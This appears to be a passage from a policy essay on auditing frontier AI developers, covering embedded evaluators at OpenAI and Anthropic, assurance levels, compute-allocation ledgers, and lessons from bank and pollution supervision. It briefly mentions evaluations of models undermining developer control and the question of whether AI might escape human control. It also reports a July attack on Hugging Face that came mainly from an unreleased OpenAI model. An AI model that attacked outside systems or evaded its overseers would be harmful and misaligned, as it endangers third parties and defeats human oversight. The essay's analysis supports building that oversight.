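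Public bodies have had no more success than other readers. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full assessment, and the company declined because the redacted parts were commercially sensitive. In a letter of December 4, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) asked again for a confidential copy by December 11. He pointed out that a reason not to publish something doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in private. Anthropic's worry about competitors is a much weaker reason to refuse a confidential copy.

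### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman promised on September 12 that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, names four organizations. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
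|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI approves in advance which employees it can talk to freely |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Bad behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
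| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It can't publish results about models used only internally |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so. According to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

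The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are the most fully disclosed. Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, with access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment beyond computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee receives the full findings, and Transluce can take complaints directly to the committee.

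The July attack on Hugging Face came mainly from a model that OpenAI never planned to release. If Transluce found a similar problem in such a model, it could tell the committee but not the public. In an emergency, telling the committee may be more useful, but a regulator would learn of the problem only if someone else reported it.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce doesn't consider its access comparable to an employee's, so OpenAI hasn't yet met Altman's promise.

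The power to ask for a delay is reasonable if it gives OpenAI time to fix a security flaw. But security researchers commonly allow 90 days for a fix, and Anthropic released three leading models between August and November, so a finding delayed that long might describe a model that few people still use.

### How sure is an auditor?

Readers need some way to compare a six-week visit with a review of a document. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much confidence they justify:

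- **AAL-1** matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about particular systems.
- **AAL-2** gives them more non-public information, makes them less dependent on the company's statements and covers the risks of the whole organization.
- **AAL-3** leaves still fewer assumptions unchecked, but isn't yet feasible.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

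Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. They also propose that findings lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them stop being true. Under that rule, METR's October conclusion would have expired when Anthropic's models became significantly more capable.

By this scale, nobody can currently assure a regulator that a determined company isn't hiding something. That seriously limits any rule that depends on catching deliberate deception, such as an agreement between rivals to slow down. The limit matters less for rules against ordinary negligence, which was enough to cause the July break-in. Some of the contributors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would benefit from more demand for audits, but the admission that the upper levels aren't ready does little to promote their services.

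Cotra, who helped investigate the July attack, thinks talk of auditing is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that auditors have no clear claims to verify because there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She would rather companies publish the evidence so researchers can work out standards. She is right about judgments of overall risk, but factual checks, such as comparing the list of hacking tests with the list of monitored systems, don't have to wait for those standards.

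### A ledger of computing

Outsiders could use compute records to answer some questions with numbers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each frontier company log every job that runs on its chips. Each entry would record the chip-hours, the chip type, the time, who or which AI agent started the job and, where relevant, the model and data involved.

The company would then convert the hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-hours, and sort the jobs into categories, with AI doing part of the sorting and people the rest. Work that makes models more capable would count as capabilities research even if it also improves safety. In their example, a company that hasn't slowed down uses 66% of its compute for capabilities and 19% for serving customers, while one that has uses 20% for capabilities and 51% for serving customers.

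The company would publish these shares perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. The company would also describe about 30 projects, picked at random in proportion to compute, from the work it had classified as something other than capabilities research. If a tenth of that compute were misclassified, the chance that at least one of the 30 projects was misclassified would be 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. If only 2% were misclassified, the chance would fall to about 45%. In either case, the auditor would still have to recognize the mistake.

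Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version is reliable enough to verify a slowdown. They estimate, from argument rather than a trial, that further checks could keep the error at about 6% even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. If that means six percentage points of all compute, a company that reported 20% for capabilities might be using 26%. An auditor could confirm that the share had fallen from 66%, but couldn't distinguish 25% from 20%.

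The log would be more credible if its total matched the chip-hours that cloud companies report. It could also have legal force. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies put the disclosure first in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later in their financial reports, where a false statement can cost them much more.

Anthropic has begun to publish related figures voluntarily. Its September post on the pace of AI development covered human oversight of its agents, the allocation of its compute, and Claude's share of the research. These measures help outsiders spot changes over time. But Anthropic chose the definitions itself, so outsiders can't use the figures to compare it fairly with OpenAI until both companies use the same categories and somebody checks the entries.

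### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a two-year experiment on 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). The plants normally chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly selected group, the researchers and the state regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

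Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, when 59% actually did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, and the plants under it also polluted less. Since the researchers changed several things at once, the study can't show how much of the improvement came from no longer letting plants choose their auditors.

Illinois's law lets developers choose and pay their auditors. Its ban on fees that depend on the result helps, but an auditor who wants to be rehired the next year still has a reason to please the developer. Transluce's unpaid pilot removes part of that incentive, but OpenAI still decides whether Transluce's staff can return for the fuller assessment planned for 2027.

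The warning from Gujarat applies to AI audits better than the remedy does. A second inspector there could measure the same chimney again and compare the reading with a legal limit. AI auditors have no agreed limit for misalignment, and two competent, honest teams might disagree. But a second team could repeat factual checks, such as counting unmonitored tests or reclassifying a sample of compute jobs.

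### What bank examiners change

There is fairly good evidence that bank supervisors, Amodei's model for embedded evaluators, make a difference. American supervisors spend extra time on the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, so a bank near the top of one district may get more attention than a bank of similar size that ranks lower in another. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) used this difference in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* and found that the banks that received more attention held less risky loans and had steadier results, without lower growth or profits.

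Losing experienced supervisors also seems to lead institutions to take more risks. In 1983, the office that supervised savings and loan associations in five southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas and lost many experienced staff. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) found that the institutions it supervised then took more risks than comparable ones elsewhere. AI companies could also take more risks if their inspectorate lost a few key people to them.

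However, bank examiners can order changes, and they work with established measures of capital and bad loans. METR's six staff at Anthropic have neither advantage. The studies therefore support a regulator with inspectors on site more than they support visitors who can only publish.

Even powerful examiners miss things or fail to act on what they see. Wells Fargo's federal supervisor had examiners at the bank while employees were opening accounts without permission. In 2017, the supervisor's own review found that it had known in 2010 of about 700 whistleblower complaints about sales incentives, and found no record that its examiners had properly followed up. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors.

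### Would a government inspector do better?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has granted. METR has ties to AI companies that might require an accountant to decline an audit. It acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at these companies, and it has worked from a research center that also hosts some of their staff.

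METR has published criticism of Anthropic despite those ties. But the reviews haven't yet forced the company to withdraw a profitable model, so they don't show what either side would do under that pressure.

Government examiners develop ties to the companies they inspect, too. After the financial crisis, the New York Federal Reserve asked the finance professor David Beim to study its supervision of large banks. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks they worked in, and one person he interviewed had seen capture set in within three weeks. Rotating inspectors between companies every year or two would help, though each new team would need months to learn the systems.

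The level of government may also matter. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) studied American banks that federal and state supervisors took turns examining on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors downgraded the banks about twice as often as state supervisors did. The difference seemed to come partly from state officials' concern for the local economy. California regulators might be lenient for the same reason, since several frontier developers have their headquarters there.

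A public inspector's clearest advantage is legal power. With statutory authority, she could demand the unredacted assessment that Byrne had to request, and a company that disliked her findings couldn't end her access. She could also share classified intelligence about threats to the company, which private evaluators might not be able to see.

Secrecy doesn't clearly favor either side. METR sorts confidential information into six levels and limits knowledge of unreleased models to the researchers involved, who use code names (METR, 2026). It still had two security incidents this year, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. The US government has had a worse breach. In 2015, it disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on more than 21 million people. Whoever inspects frontier developers will become a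 target for the same spies who target the developers.

Skilled inspectors are scarce, and the US government would have trouble competing for them. The ordinary federal pay scale stops at about $200,000 a year, less than two months of Anthropic's average compensation per employee. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, enough to employ 100 people at $350,000 a year for two years. But Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited researchers who test unreleased models, so a government can build a capable team if it pays more than usual and offers interesting work.

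More inspectors would not be enough without judgment about where to send them. In a second Gujarat experiment, which Duflo and the same co-authors published in 2018, the state doubled its inspections of some plants but had to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The researchers estimated that visits the inspectors chose themselves reduced pollution three times as much as the random ones. Frontier developers are few enough for an agency to visit them all, but its staff would still have to choose which of thousands of training runs and tests to examine. They need enough access to follow up a suspicion, and a scope agreed in advance with the company may not allow that.

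A law could combine public power with private skill by having a federal agency license evaluators, assign them to companies, pay them from a fee on all frontier developers, and recheck some of their work. Brundage and colleagues propose a related body to oversee the auditors, modeled on the one that has inspected American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. Amodei already wants federal law to include embedded evaluators. The important change for Anthropic would be that it could no longer choose METR or send it away.
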